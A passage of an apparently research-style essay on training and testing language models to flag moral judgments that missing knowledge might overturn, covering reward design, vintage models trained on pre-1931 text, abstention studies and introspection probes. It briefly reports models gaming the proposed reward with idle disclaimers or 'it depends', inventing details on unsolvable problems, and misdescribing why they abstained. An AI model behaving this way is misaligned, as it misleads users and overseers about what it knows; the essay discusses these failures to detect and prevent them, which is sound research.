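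The main weakness is that neither the data nor the reward establishes that a gap is real. Qwen3-14B wrote the questions using concepts it already had, so they are unlikely to depend on a concept it lacked. It may have been able to answer some of them by combining what it knew about biology and economics. Every training question also called for a certificate, so a model that never answered anything would have done just as well. Although the paper's title mentions calibration, the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model isn't trained to make it accurate.

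Sahoo acknowledges that word overlap is a crude measure and suggests replacing it with human ratings of the certificates. Human ratings would help, but raters can't recognize a gap they share with the model. The separate fields are still a good idea because they make a vague disclaimer easy to spot. A flag would often be more useful if it proposed a test, such as weighing the mirrored dog, instead of a search query.

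### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and both documents mention uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company intends for its model Claude and is used in training. Anthropic wants Claude to handle real decisions skillfully, including those involving moral uncertainty and disagreement. In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, the blogger rickmossart quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral knowledge as still developing and says that Claude can try to have calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions. rickmossart finds this too weak to be much guidance.

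OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised document lists honesty and transparency among five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

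Flagging missing knowledge is different from expressing uncertainty between ethical positions. A model could divide its confidence carefully among moral theories and still call the mirrored dog healthy. The theories might all imply that the owner should not let the dog starve, but none of them covers the handedness of its proteins. It is also unclear what would count as calibration for ethical positions, because nobody can look up which theory turned out to be true, while a flag with a date can be checked against an outcome.

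OpenAI's request that models be truthful about uncertainty comes closer to asking them to report missing knowledge, but a model can only report uncertainty it has recognized. Examples that include hard cases could help teach models to recognize it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

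### A design for training on value concepts

The parts described so far suggest a way to train a model to flag its value judgments. The proposal below combines them, but none of the studies above tests it.

Each training record would contain a past value judgment, its date, what people knew at the time, and whether a later discovery changed the verdict for people with the same values. "Milk that smells fresh is wholesome," from 1800, is a good record because Koch's discovery overturned it without anyone's values having to change. The pardon of soldiers whom the British army had shot for cowardice is a poor one because public attitudes to military executions had also changed.

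The data also needs stable controls, which are judgments that later discoveries did not overturn, and these should resemble the overturned judgments as closely as possible. For the milk example, a good control is a judgment about the same milk after boiling. Koch's discovery gave people no reason to reject boiled milk, since boiling kills the bacteria. If the controls were all about arithmetic or good manners, the model could score well by flagging anything medical or old-fashioned. Following SuffiCE, each overturned judgment could also appear with the discovery included, in which case the model should change its verdict and drop the flag.

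A control is stable only as far as anyone knows. Someone who compiled these records in 1980 might have included, as a control, the judgment that newborns could safely have surgery without painkillers. Each control's label should therefore give the date up to which the judgment had not been overturned.

The share of changed judgments in the training records also matters, because a model trained on too many of them will overstate the chance of change. If half the training records changed, a calibrated model would give judgments an average 50% chance of changing. If only 2% of judgments change in everyday use, and the two sets of cases are otherwise alike, the developer can correct for the difference by multiplying the model's odds by 0.02/0.98. An 80% chance of change, or odds of 4 to 1, then becomes odds of about 0.08 to 1, or a chance of roughly 7.5%.

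For unsettled variables, the model could learn to give conditional answers of the form "if X, then Y." An answer about boiling lobsters might contain three numbers: a 50% chance that lobsters feel pain, a 75% chance that people would condemn boiling them if science established that they do, and a 5% chance that people would condemn it if science established that they don't. Together these give

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.40

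or a 40% chance that people with a full understanding of lobster pain would condemn the practice. Trainers could check that the numbers fit together. They could also compare the 75% with a survey in which people imagine that scientists have settled the question, though people may not act as they predict. This gives some feedback decades before anyone settles the question itself. It does little for a missing variable, where the model can fill in X only with a description of its role, such as "whatever makes the meat nourish one dog and not the other."

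The reward should make idle flags costly. Let p be the model's stated probability that a judgment will change, y be 1 if it changes and 0 if it does not, and s be 1 if the model shows the user a flag and 0 if it keeps quiet. One possible reward is

reward = −(p − y)² + s × [0.9y − 0.1(1 − y)]

The squared term rewards the model for reporting p honestly, whether or not the user sees it. The rest of the reward adds 0.9 for flagging a judgment that changes and subtracts 0.1 for flagging one that does not, so showing a flag raises the expected reward only if the chance of change is above 10%. For example, flagging the judgment about the mirrored dog, which has a 20% chance of changing, gains 0.10 on average, while flagging the one about the spaniel with trimmed claws, which has a 0.1% chance, loses about 0.10.

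If 20 of 1,000 judgments change, a model loses 80 points on this part of the reward by flagging all 1,000, scores 0 by flagging none, and gains 5 by flagging 100 that include 15 of the 20 changes. The 10% threshold is only an example, and it should be lower when a mistake could kill someone than when it could waste a few hours.

The trainers would have to fix the judgments in advance. Otherwise the model could always answer "it depends," which no discovery can overturn. This is the same trick as giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, but a reward for right answers can't prevent it here because nobody knows them yet.

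Trainers could also score the description of a gap with a proper scoring rule instead of counting words. The model would divide 100% among several places where the gap might be. For the mirrored dog, these might be food, breathing, movement and everything else. Suppose the correct answer is food. If the model put 60% on food and 20%, 10% and 10% on the others, the squared errors would add up to 0.22. If it put 25% on each, they would add up to 0.75, so a model that spread its probability evenly would score badly. However, someone has to write the list, and a person who already knows the answer could easily give it away.

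Finding enough records would probably be hard. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions, but there may be only a few hundred clear historical cases in which a discovery changed a value judgment. Trainers could add cases set in invented worlds. In one, a fictional mineral could be harmless until it touches a fictional fungus, and the model would have to judge whether the mineral is safe before anyone has described the fungus. A model might learn to be cautious in general from such stories, or only learn how people write puzzles.

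Another problem with the historical records is that current models have already been trained on text about most of the discoveries. If a model flags the milk example from 1800 only because it learned about Koch's work in training, it has not learned to detect missing knowledge. The records would be much more useful for training a vintage language model, which is trained only on text from before the discovery.

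## Testing flags against knowledge the model was never given

A tester can't grade a flag about a fact that nobody knows. If a model estimates a 30% chance that new knowledge will change how people judge some farming practice, that knowledge may take decades to arrive, if it ever does. The tester can avoid the wait by using knowledge that people already have but the model lacks. A model trained on no text about Koch's bacteria is in much the same position as the cook in 1800, and the tester knows whether later knowledge changed the judgment about the milk.

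Tests of this kind already exist for ordinary facts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses questions with definite answers that the model can't know, for example because the event happened after its training data ended or because the testers withheld a figure from a document. An older test set, SelfAware, used questions nobody can answer, so a grader could check only whether the model hedged. The closest work on value judgments comes from research on moral reasoning.

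### Noticing that a moral case lacks information

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six language models twelve short moral cases from earlier research. Each model had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a verdict, and say what further information might matter. People without philosophical training did the same, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs.

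Four of the six models narrowly beat the human answers at identifying further information. DeepSeek V3, the best of the four, would win about 55% of the time against the human answers, according to the statistical model that Kilov and colleagues fitted to the comparisons.

These cases were flawed as tests because their writers had already left out nearly everything irrelevant. For a second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new cases, removed morally loaded words, and surrounded the relevant features with details that didn't matter. Three of the models now did worse than ordinary people at picking out the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won only about 41% of comparisons. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash was clearly better than the human answers at noticing missing information. Professional philosophers, added for this round, did no better than anyone else. All six models are now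 old, so the drop between the two experiments is more informative than any model's score.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, judge models more favorably after changing the task. They use MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. When models simply discussed the dilemmas, they covered about 60% to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write their own lists. On 100 cases, the lists from three leading models contained 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points.

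They also counted the points that only one side listed, using eleven models and 100 cases chosen to favor the humans. The models listed 5,748 points that the philosophers didn't, 2.26 times the 2,542 that only the philosophers listed. Of these, 829 of the models' points and 285 of the philosophers' concerned epistemic humility, such as admitting uncertainty or a limited perspective.

This is weaker evidence for flags than it looks, because the models listed more of almost everything. Epistemic humility made up 14% of their extra points and 11% of the philosophers', a small difference. GPT-5.4, which had the highest ratio of any contestant at 4.44, also helped judge which points were unique. A small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, captured 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Long lists of points that suit almost any dilemma could partly explain this.

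Both studies mostly cover unmeasured facts, like the guest's allergy, because a model gets credit for asking about something only if an assessor or a philosopher can see that it matters. Assessors in 1800 would not have preferred an answer that asked to examine the milk under a microscope, because they did not know that microbes could cause disease.

### Language models that stop at a date

Testing for a missing variable requires a model whose whole ontology lacks it. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't reliably work. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later knowledge still gets into the answers, especially when it is only indirectly relevant to the question, as discoveries usually are to moral judgments.

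A vintage language model is trained only on text from before a cutoff date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which credits the term to the researcher Owain Evans, describes one whose training text stops at the end of 1930, the public domain cutoff in the United States. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose text stops just before the First World War. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with the First Opium War as its cutoff. In the table, a token is a word or a piece of one.

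| Model | Parameters | Training text | Some later material that got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | the Second World War, the United Nations |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | Czechoslovakia (1918), the US Civil Rights Act (1964) |
| Lüshi-1840 | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion characters of Chinese | a 1924 editor's notes, prefaces from the 1840s |

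Models learn old text from scans. Conventional scanning software makes so many mistakes that, for the same amount of computing, a model learns only 30% as well from its output as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer AI-based software transcribes the pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts.

Misdated books also let later knowledge into the training data. Libraries file a journal under the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass as a publication from before 1913. This is how text about the Civil Rights Act got into TypewriterLM's training data. The Chinese books had no publication dates. Liu first dated each one by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Liu then had a current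 language model sort the books using their titles, categories and opening lines. Liu searched the result for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not checked for, and still found some.

A third route is the training that teaches a text predictor to answer questions. Levine and colleagues made talkie's first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period, but then used Claude models to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it. An earlier, smaller version spoke in listicles after this training. This is a problem for a test of flags, since talkie could also have picked up a modern assistant's habit of hedging. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting every answer in their training examples to words from a source passage written before the cutoff, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this."

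### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

All three teams checked their cutoffs by measuring surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. It rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

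Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise in TypewriterLM, but not in a modern model. They also tested vintage models on 1,744 of the events. Under a strict standard for a right answer, no model answered correctly for more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. This is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems, because the best version of TypewriterLM answered correctly for only 6.2% of the events *before* its cutoff, and a model that can't recall most of its training data will also fail to show most of what has leaked. On events before its own cutoff, talkie did better, at 34.5%.

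Liu's results show that surprisal mostly reflects how much of the record of a given year a model's training text covers. It doesn't show whether that text includes a particular discovery. Liu tested Lüshi-1840 on court annals that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927, and divided its surprisal by that of a modern model. The ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, while general-purpose modern models showed almost no difference. The rise was gradual, beginning decades before 1840 and speeding up in the 1820s. The court chronicles in the training text stop at 1820, because officials compiled those for the next reign only in 1856. When Liu added later court records to the training text of a smaller model, the corresponding figure fell from 1.33 to 1.16. Liu also reports that none of the knowledge tests would have exposed the later text known to be in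 the corpus.

Asking the model isn't a safe way to check that it lacks a piece of knowledge either. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie rates a second world war as unlikely, but Levine and colleagues found that it has knowledge of some details of that war.

### What vintage models have said about morals and about their own ignorance

Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's moral judgments with GPT-5.5's as part of an experiment on how people today see the past. They turned twelve old survey questions, on subjects such as the death penalty and paid work for married women, into unfinished sentences and had each model complete them with a verdict and a reason. The models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions.

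This shows that a vintage model can hold different moral views from a current one, but not that those views are typical of its period. On the eight items that came from Gallup polls, talkie agreed with the oldest available result five times, about what coin flips would produce. The polls date from 1936 or later, so they are an imperfect standard for the views of that period.

We can learn little about missing knowledge from the study, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately excluded questions whose answers depend on factual discoveries. They rejected a poll question about whether smoking causes lung cancer, reasoning that changes in people's answers would reflect medical research rather than morality. A test of flags would need moral questions that depend on that sort of research, such as whether it is kind to send cigarettes to a hospital patient.

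*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes 62 questions that test whether vintage models can recognize what they don't know. A model should decline these questions because the answers require information not known at the time. Each question names the thing in doubt, though, so it gives the model a variable that would otherwise be missing. The paper's wider results are still useful for choosing a method. Talkie did better than the larger modern models tested when the comparison used the probabilities that models gave to right and wrong answers, but vintage models could not compete with commercial models when they had to write answers freely.

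Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, found a similar split in a small model of Classical Chinese. They didn't date its training text, so the model has no strict cutoff, but modern subjects are foreign to it. Its perplexity, a measure closely related to surprisal, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. Yet it used phrases such as "I do not know" in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions and only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Asked what Bitcoin was, it explained the rules for presenting ritual jade at court. Ministers in old Chinese texts use such phrases out of politeness, saying "this foolish minister does not know" and then answering in detail.

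The comparison of phrases uses seven snapshots of one training run, so the reversal may not be real. But none of the seven English and Japanese models that Chen and colleagues also tested expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. A tester who simply asked a vintage model for flags would probably learn how writers of its period expressed doubt.

### Building the test

No published study appears to have asked a vintage model which of its moral judgments new knowledge might overturn. The following design would do so, and it suits a model whose training data stops at 1930.

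In 1930 doctors regarded German measles as a mild illness, and few people would have blamed a pregnant teacher for visiting a pupil who had it. In 1941 the Australian eye surgeon Norman Gregg reported cataracts in babies whose mothers had caught German measles early in pregnancy. People already cared about babies, but their judgment of such a visit changed as doctors accepted the finding.

1. Collect judgments like this one, which people could understand and would have accepted in 1930 and which a later discovery overturned.
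2. Give each one at least two stable controls. Here, a teacher who isn't pregnant visits the same pupil, and the pregnant teacher visits a pupil with a broken leg.
3. Check that the discovery is absent, by searching the training text for it and by comparing the model's surprisal at a true statement of it with its surprisal at a false one.
4. Ask for a verdict on each case and record it.
5. Ask how likely it is that new knowledge will reverse that verdict by 1990 for people with the same aims, and what the knowledge might concern.
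6. Tell the model about the discovery and ask for the verdict again.

The controls are meant to catch shortcuts. A model that flagged everything about pregnancy would give the visits to both pupils the same number, and one that flagged every infection would give both teachers the same number. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) shows how to run such a check. Its original unanswerable questions were about the future and its answerable ones about the present, so a model could have scored perfectly by declining anything in the future tense. The researchers therefore added 48 answerable questions about the future and 54 unanswerable ones about the present. Their trained model answered 95.8% of the added future questions and declined all of the added present ones, which rules out the shortcut.

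A model could pass both checks on the German measles case by reasoning that infections sometimes reach an unborn child, as doctors in 1930 knew syphilis did. This would be a good flag because a careful judge at the time could have made the same argument.

A weak model needs help producing the probability in step 5. The tester could compare the probabilities the model assigns to two endings of a sentence about the visit, one saying that later doctors found it harmless and the other that they found it dangerous. A better approach might be to first train the model on factual questions whose answers appear in books from before 1931, with the scoring rule that Damani and colleagues used. This would give it practice in stating probabilities without exposing it to later discoveries.

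Step 6 separates missing facts from different values. If the model is told about the cataracts and still approves of the visit, then either it can't use the information or it doesn't share the aims that made other people change their minds. In both cases the item doesn't test the model's flags, and the tester should set it aside. If the model's verdict on the broken leg changed after the same news, that would be a sign that it was only reacting to the tone of the question.

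### Working out the scores

If the tester draws one control at random for each changed judgment, half of the items are changed judgments and half are stable ones. The Brier score is then the average of the squared errors on the two halves.

| Probability of change that the model states | Squared error, changed items | Squared error, stable items | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
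| 0.9 on everything | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 0.02 on everything | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 on changed items, 0.4 on stable ones | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 on changed items, 0.2 on stable ones | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A model that attaches a strong warning to every item scores 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 0.5 to every item. If it can separate the items even weakly, assigning 0.6 to those that need a warning and 0.4 to the rest, its score improves to 0.16.

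If about 2% of everyday judgments change, a model that gives a 0.02 probability of change is accurate for everyday judgments, but its estimate is too low for a test in which half of the items changed. The tester can correct for this by telling the model beforehand that half of the items changed, or by multiplying its odds by 49 afterward, which turns 2% into 50%.

A score very close to zero should worry the tester, because it suggests that the model knows about the discoveries. Levine and colleagues trained a model with the same design as talkie on modern web text, which gives some idea of how a model scores when it does know about them. If talkie did as well as that model, the likely explanation would be a leak.

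The number of items matters too. If a test pairs each of 20 changed judgments with a control, a model that guessed would give the higher probability to the changed judgment in about 10 pairs, and it would do so in 15 or more only about 2% of the time. So 20 good pairs could show that a model has some ability to flag, provided the pairs are independent, but they are too few to show whether the model should have said 70% when it said 80%.

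### Filtered subjects and invented worlds

A developer could instead train a modern model on text with one subject removed. Yakura and colleagues suggest something close to this. They would take a model whose training data stops at 1930 and continue its training toward 1950 in two versions, one with material about the Second World War and one without. They add that the texts for the version without the war would have to be constructed rather than filtered, because nearly everything from those years refers to it.

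German measles presents the same problem on a smaller scale. Removing medical articles about its effects in pregnancy would still leave mentions of those effects in vaccination leaflets, parents' recollections, and an Agatha Christie novel whose plot depends on them. A model could also learn from a school's sickness policy that pregnant staff should stay away, without learning why. It would then reach the modern verdict anyway, leaving nothing to flag. If the filtering worked, though, the comparison would be much cleaner than with talkie, since the filtered and unfiltered models would differ in little besides their knowledge of this subject.

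Invented worlds could be used to test a model as well as train it, and they don't require a new model. The tester describes a world but leaves out a rule about what causes harm and the variable it depends on. For instance, two batches of a mineral might look identical, but the miners who handle one of them sleep badly. The tester asks the model whether selling the mineral is acceptable and how likely its answer is to change, then reveals the rule. The description has to contain some evidence of the variable, like the bad sleep, or no model could do better than guess.

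| Method | Is the knowledge really absent? | Model | Supply of test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage model | mostly, with some leaks | weak | limited by history |
| Filtered modern model | hard to ensure, because later text refers to the subject in so many places | potentially strong, but each subject needs new training | limited by history |
| Invented world | the particular rule is, but the general idea probably isn't | any current model | unlimited |

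In an invented world, a person has to think of the hidden variable, and a current model has probably read about something like it. Slow poisoning by a mineral, for example, is an old idea. The variable is then closer to an unmeasured fact than to a concept the model lacks, so success would show that the model can spot an unexplained difference, not that it can sense the limits of its ontology. Invented questions also tend to contain clues in their wording. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* acknowledges that its made-up unanswerable questions often contained words such as "hidden" and "covered," which a model could have learned to recognize. A story that dwells on the miners' sleep gives the model the same kind of clue.

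It would make sense to use invented worlds for practice and wherever many cases are needed, and to keep historical cases for the final test. If a model did well on the invented worlds but no better than chance on the historical cases, the practice would not have carried over.

### What could spoil the results

A vintage model's failure would be hard to interpret, because the model might miss the danger to the pregnant teacher if it can't follow the question. On a set of difficult grade-school science questions, where guessing gets about 25% right, Luo and colleagues report 27.9% for TypewriterLM and 35.6% for talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would help, but the model would still be far behind current ones. Filtering could produce a stronger model but would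 cost much more.

A correct flag can also mislead if someone had already raised the doubt. Leaded gasoline, for example, is a poor test for a model whose training data stops at 1930. Research over the following decades showed how badly it harmed children, but the physician Alice Hamilton had publicly warned against it in 1925 and newspapers covered the dispute, so a model that flagged it might just be repeating her. The same is true to some extent of surgery on newborns, because people disagreed about infant pain long before the 1987 trial. Such items belong in a separate group that tests whether a model can report an unsettled variable. Searching only for the later term can miss them, because the people who raised the doubt used other words.

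Some verdicts changed because values changed. Most of the questions Yakura and colleagues put to talkie concern such verdicts, including those on interracial marriage and women in high office. A model could do well on them by predicting the direction of social change. Luo and colleagues also warn that later social values may leak into a vintage model without any of their tests detecting it. A model with a faint trace of modern attitudes would flag the right items for the wrong reason. Telling the model about the discovery helps identify these cases, because a verdict that rests on values should barely change. A flag that passes this check may still be only a learned phrase.

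Hindsight is the hardest problem to avoid. Anyone who writes test items today knows which judgments failed, and will tend to include the detail that turned out to matter. Few people in 1930 would have mentioned that the teacher was pregnant when describing her visit to a child with a mild illness. Filtering a subject out of the training data has the same problem, because someone has to know what to remove. So does inventing a world, because its author knows the rule.

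One remedy is to sample the test items systematically from historical sources. Researchers could take every tenth piece of advice from household medical guides and nursing manuals of the 1920s, keep the original wording, and ask the model about each one before anyone looks up whether it held up. Doctors and historians who had not seen the model's answers would then mark which pieces of advice a later discovery overturned. Most would turn out to be stable, so finding 20 that changed would take a large sample, about 1,000 pieces of advice if the rate is 2%. The researchers would also learn whether 2% is close to the true rate, which nobody seems to have measured.

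## Telling a real flag from a learned disclaimer

A model trained to flag its value judgments may learn to respond to certain words rather than to gaps in its knowledge. If its trainers mostly reward flags on questions that contain words such as "harm" and "cruel," it can learn to add "this may depend on facts we do not yet know" whenever those words appear. The sentence would often be true, but the model would write it whether or not it lacked knowledge relevant to the question.

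*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes criteria for when a model's report about itself is more than a habit. The report has to be accurate, and it has to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model also has to register the state internally before putting it into words, rather than just infer it from its own earlier output. A flag doesn't need to meet all of these criteria, because it is mainly a claim about the world. A model could flag the mirror-imaged dog by reasoning that nobody has done such an operation before, without any insight into its own workings. But the flag must depend on the missing knowledge, and testers can check that from outside the model.

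### Changing the case and watching the flag

One check is to vary a question's wording separately from whether the model lacks relevant knowledge. The table shows the probabilities that two hypothetical models, both with the knowledge of a vet in 1800, might assign to their verdicts changing.

| Case and question | Real flag | Learned disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored dog: "Would it be cruel to send this dog home?" | 20% | 20% |
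| Mirrored dog: "Can this dog go home today?" | 20% | 1% |
| Spaniel with trimmed claws: "Would it be cruel to send this dog home?" | 0.1% | 20% |
| Spaniel with trimmed claws: "Can this dog go home today?" | 0.1% | 1% |

The real flag depends on the operation, while the learned disclaimer depends on whether the word "cruel" appears. A tester who asked only the first question could not tell them apart. Small shifts in probability are harmless, since nobody's probabilities are perfectly stable, but a drop from 20% to 1% because of one word is a problem.

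Subtler cues than "cruel" could also reveal the answer. In some earlier experiments, models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity, and the researchers took success as a sign of self-knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that simple classifiers given only the input did about as well as the models. In one case, classifiers given just two names, such as "France" and "Rome," got 50% of the labels right, compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B. Researchers could use the same control to test flags. If a small classifier given only the wording of the questions can identify the overturned judgments as well as the model does, the model may be relying on wording too.

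The model should also drop the flag when someone supplies the missing fact, but not when someone supplies an irrelevant one. If it drops the flag when told the dog's blood group in technical language, just as it does when told about handedness, it has probably learned to stop hedging whenever a prompt sounds expert.

A flag should also affect what the model does. If the model is managing the dog's aftercare, it should arrange for someone to weigh the dog, or keep it at the clinic for a few days. Sending it home with no follow-up would suggest that the flag was only a phrase. Kirichenko and colleagues saw similar behavior in the reasoning models they tested, which expressed doubt and then answered anyway. The tester can also change the stakes. If a mistake would waste an afternoon rather than kill the dog, the model should take fewer precautions, but the probability it gives should stay the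 same.

Passing these checks means less if the developer has trained the model on them, so some should be kept for the final test.

### Abstention that the prompt creates

Related checks on ordinary trivia questions have gone badly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used prompts that stated a scoring rule with a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer nothing and an abstention 0.75, so a model should have answered only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. Raising the threshold should have led to more abstentions.

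Twelve versions of small open models abstained on an average of 20% of the questions at this threshold. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain," the rate rose to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 points with that line, compared with 5.5 points without it. Moon found almost as little change in four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions and so had more room to abstain more often.

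Moon also trained one model to follow the threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the model answered only 1% of the questions. After Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words," it answered at least 93% of them. Someone who asked for a short reply about the mirrored dog might not get the flag for the same reason, which is another reason to ask about it separately.

The trained model chose which questions to answer no better than a control trained on a different model's labels. Moon concludes that the model had learned which questions are generally hard rather than what it knew itself. A flag based on general difficulty would still be useful, but it would not have helped with the milk in 1800, which looked like an easy case.

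Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that models can abstain merely because the prompt gives them the option. They gave three commercial models logic questions whose answers were all either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as an option cut accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. An unrelated word had almost as large an effect, and one model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." An extra option made little difference on questions with four answers to choose from.

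When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. The researchers take this to show that the models could have answered, but this is only partly convincing because guessing would get 50% right. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answers to about a third of these questions, and many of the other abstentions may have been honest.

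The models were worse at explaining their abstentions than at abstaining. When asked whether they had been unable to answer or the question had been unanswerable, they chose the second explanation at least 94.6% of the time. A flag with the same fault would present information the model could look up as unknown to everyone, so the reader would have no reason to look it up.

### Signals inside the model

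A model can also register a gap internally and fail to mention it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models math problems that lacked essential information. One asked for the value of (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) without defining ⊗. The researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems. Sometimes they invented the missing details or kept returning to the same doubt until they ran out of space.

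Liu and colleagues trained probes to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Probes are small classifiers that read a single property from a model's internal activity. By the end of the model's reasoning, most of the probes were right more than 80% of the time. The researchers also built a system that prompted the model to abstain when its internal activity indicated that a problem was unsolvable. For the weakest model, this raised abstention on unsolvable problems from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on solvable ones fell by only about one point.

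The probes may have detected doubts that the models had already written in their reasoning, so they don't prove that the models had hidden insight. This hardly matters to a developer, because a doubt left out of the final answer doesn't help the person reading that answer, wherever the doubt first appeared.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more specific signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, each active only occasionally. One feature was active for names the model could recall facts about, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine," and another for names it couldn't, such as "Turquoise Submarine." Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar names, and could also make it refuse one about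 a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature led it to make up facts about a player who does not exist. These refusals meet Lindsey's condition that a report depend on the internal state it reports.

### Why a missing variable gives a probe no target

Researchers used labels to find both of these signals. Liu and colleagues trained their probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, and Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by whether the model got facts about them right. Probes for moral concepts also use labels. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral concern, including care and fairness, using 32 pairs of sentences for each. One sentence in each pair raised the concern and the other was neutral.

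Such pairs are easy to write for an unmeasured fact. One version of the dinner mentions whether the guest has a peanut allergy, and the other leaves it out. But nobody can write them for a missing variable. For example, a vet in 1800 could not have sorted operations into those that change the handedness of molecules and those that don't.

There may also be nothing inside the model for a probe to find. A question about "Turquoise Submarine" contains something unfamiliar, but a question asked in 1800 about the infected milk would have seemed entirely familiar.

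Hindsight offers a partial way around this. Researchers could run a vintage model on judgments that later discoveries overturned, and on matched controls, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe might pick up signs of novelty or thin evidence. Researchers would need to test it on kinds of discovery left out of its training, since a probe trained on cases about germs and vitamins might only have learned to recognize questions about food.

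Even a successful probe would not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's internal activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance, at 11.1%. A probe reached 37.2% even on an untrained version with random weights.

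### Whether models can report their own states

Lindsey's study, which Anthropic first released in 2025, is the best-known evidence that a model's reports can depend on what is happening inside it. Lindsey recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey had told the model that someone might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually failed.

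Success rates in later work depend heavily on training. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections and never reported one that wasn't there. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity behind its refusals, it detected 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of the trials without an injection. The version without assistant training reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, much like a learned disclaimer.

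The same paper compared ways of training another model, OLMo. After OLMo learned to imitate good answers, it reported injections more often when there were none. After it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, it could tell when an injection was present, though only modestly well. The training answers weren't about injections, so it's uncertain whether the result applies to flags, but it gives trainers a reason to try training on pairs of good and idle flags.

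Singh and colleagues doubt that the models specifically detect interference with their internal activity. They added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had done well on the original task often reported these as injections too, and they still couldn't distinguish the two cases when the possible answers included the prompt as the cause. A general sense that something is odd would explain both results.

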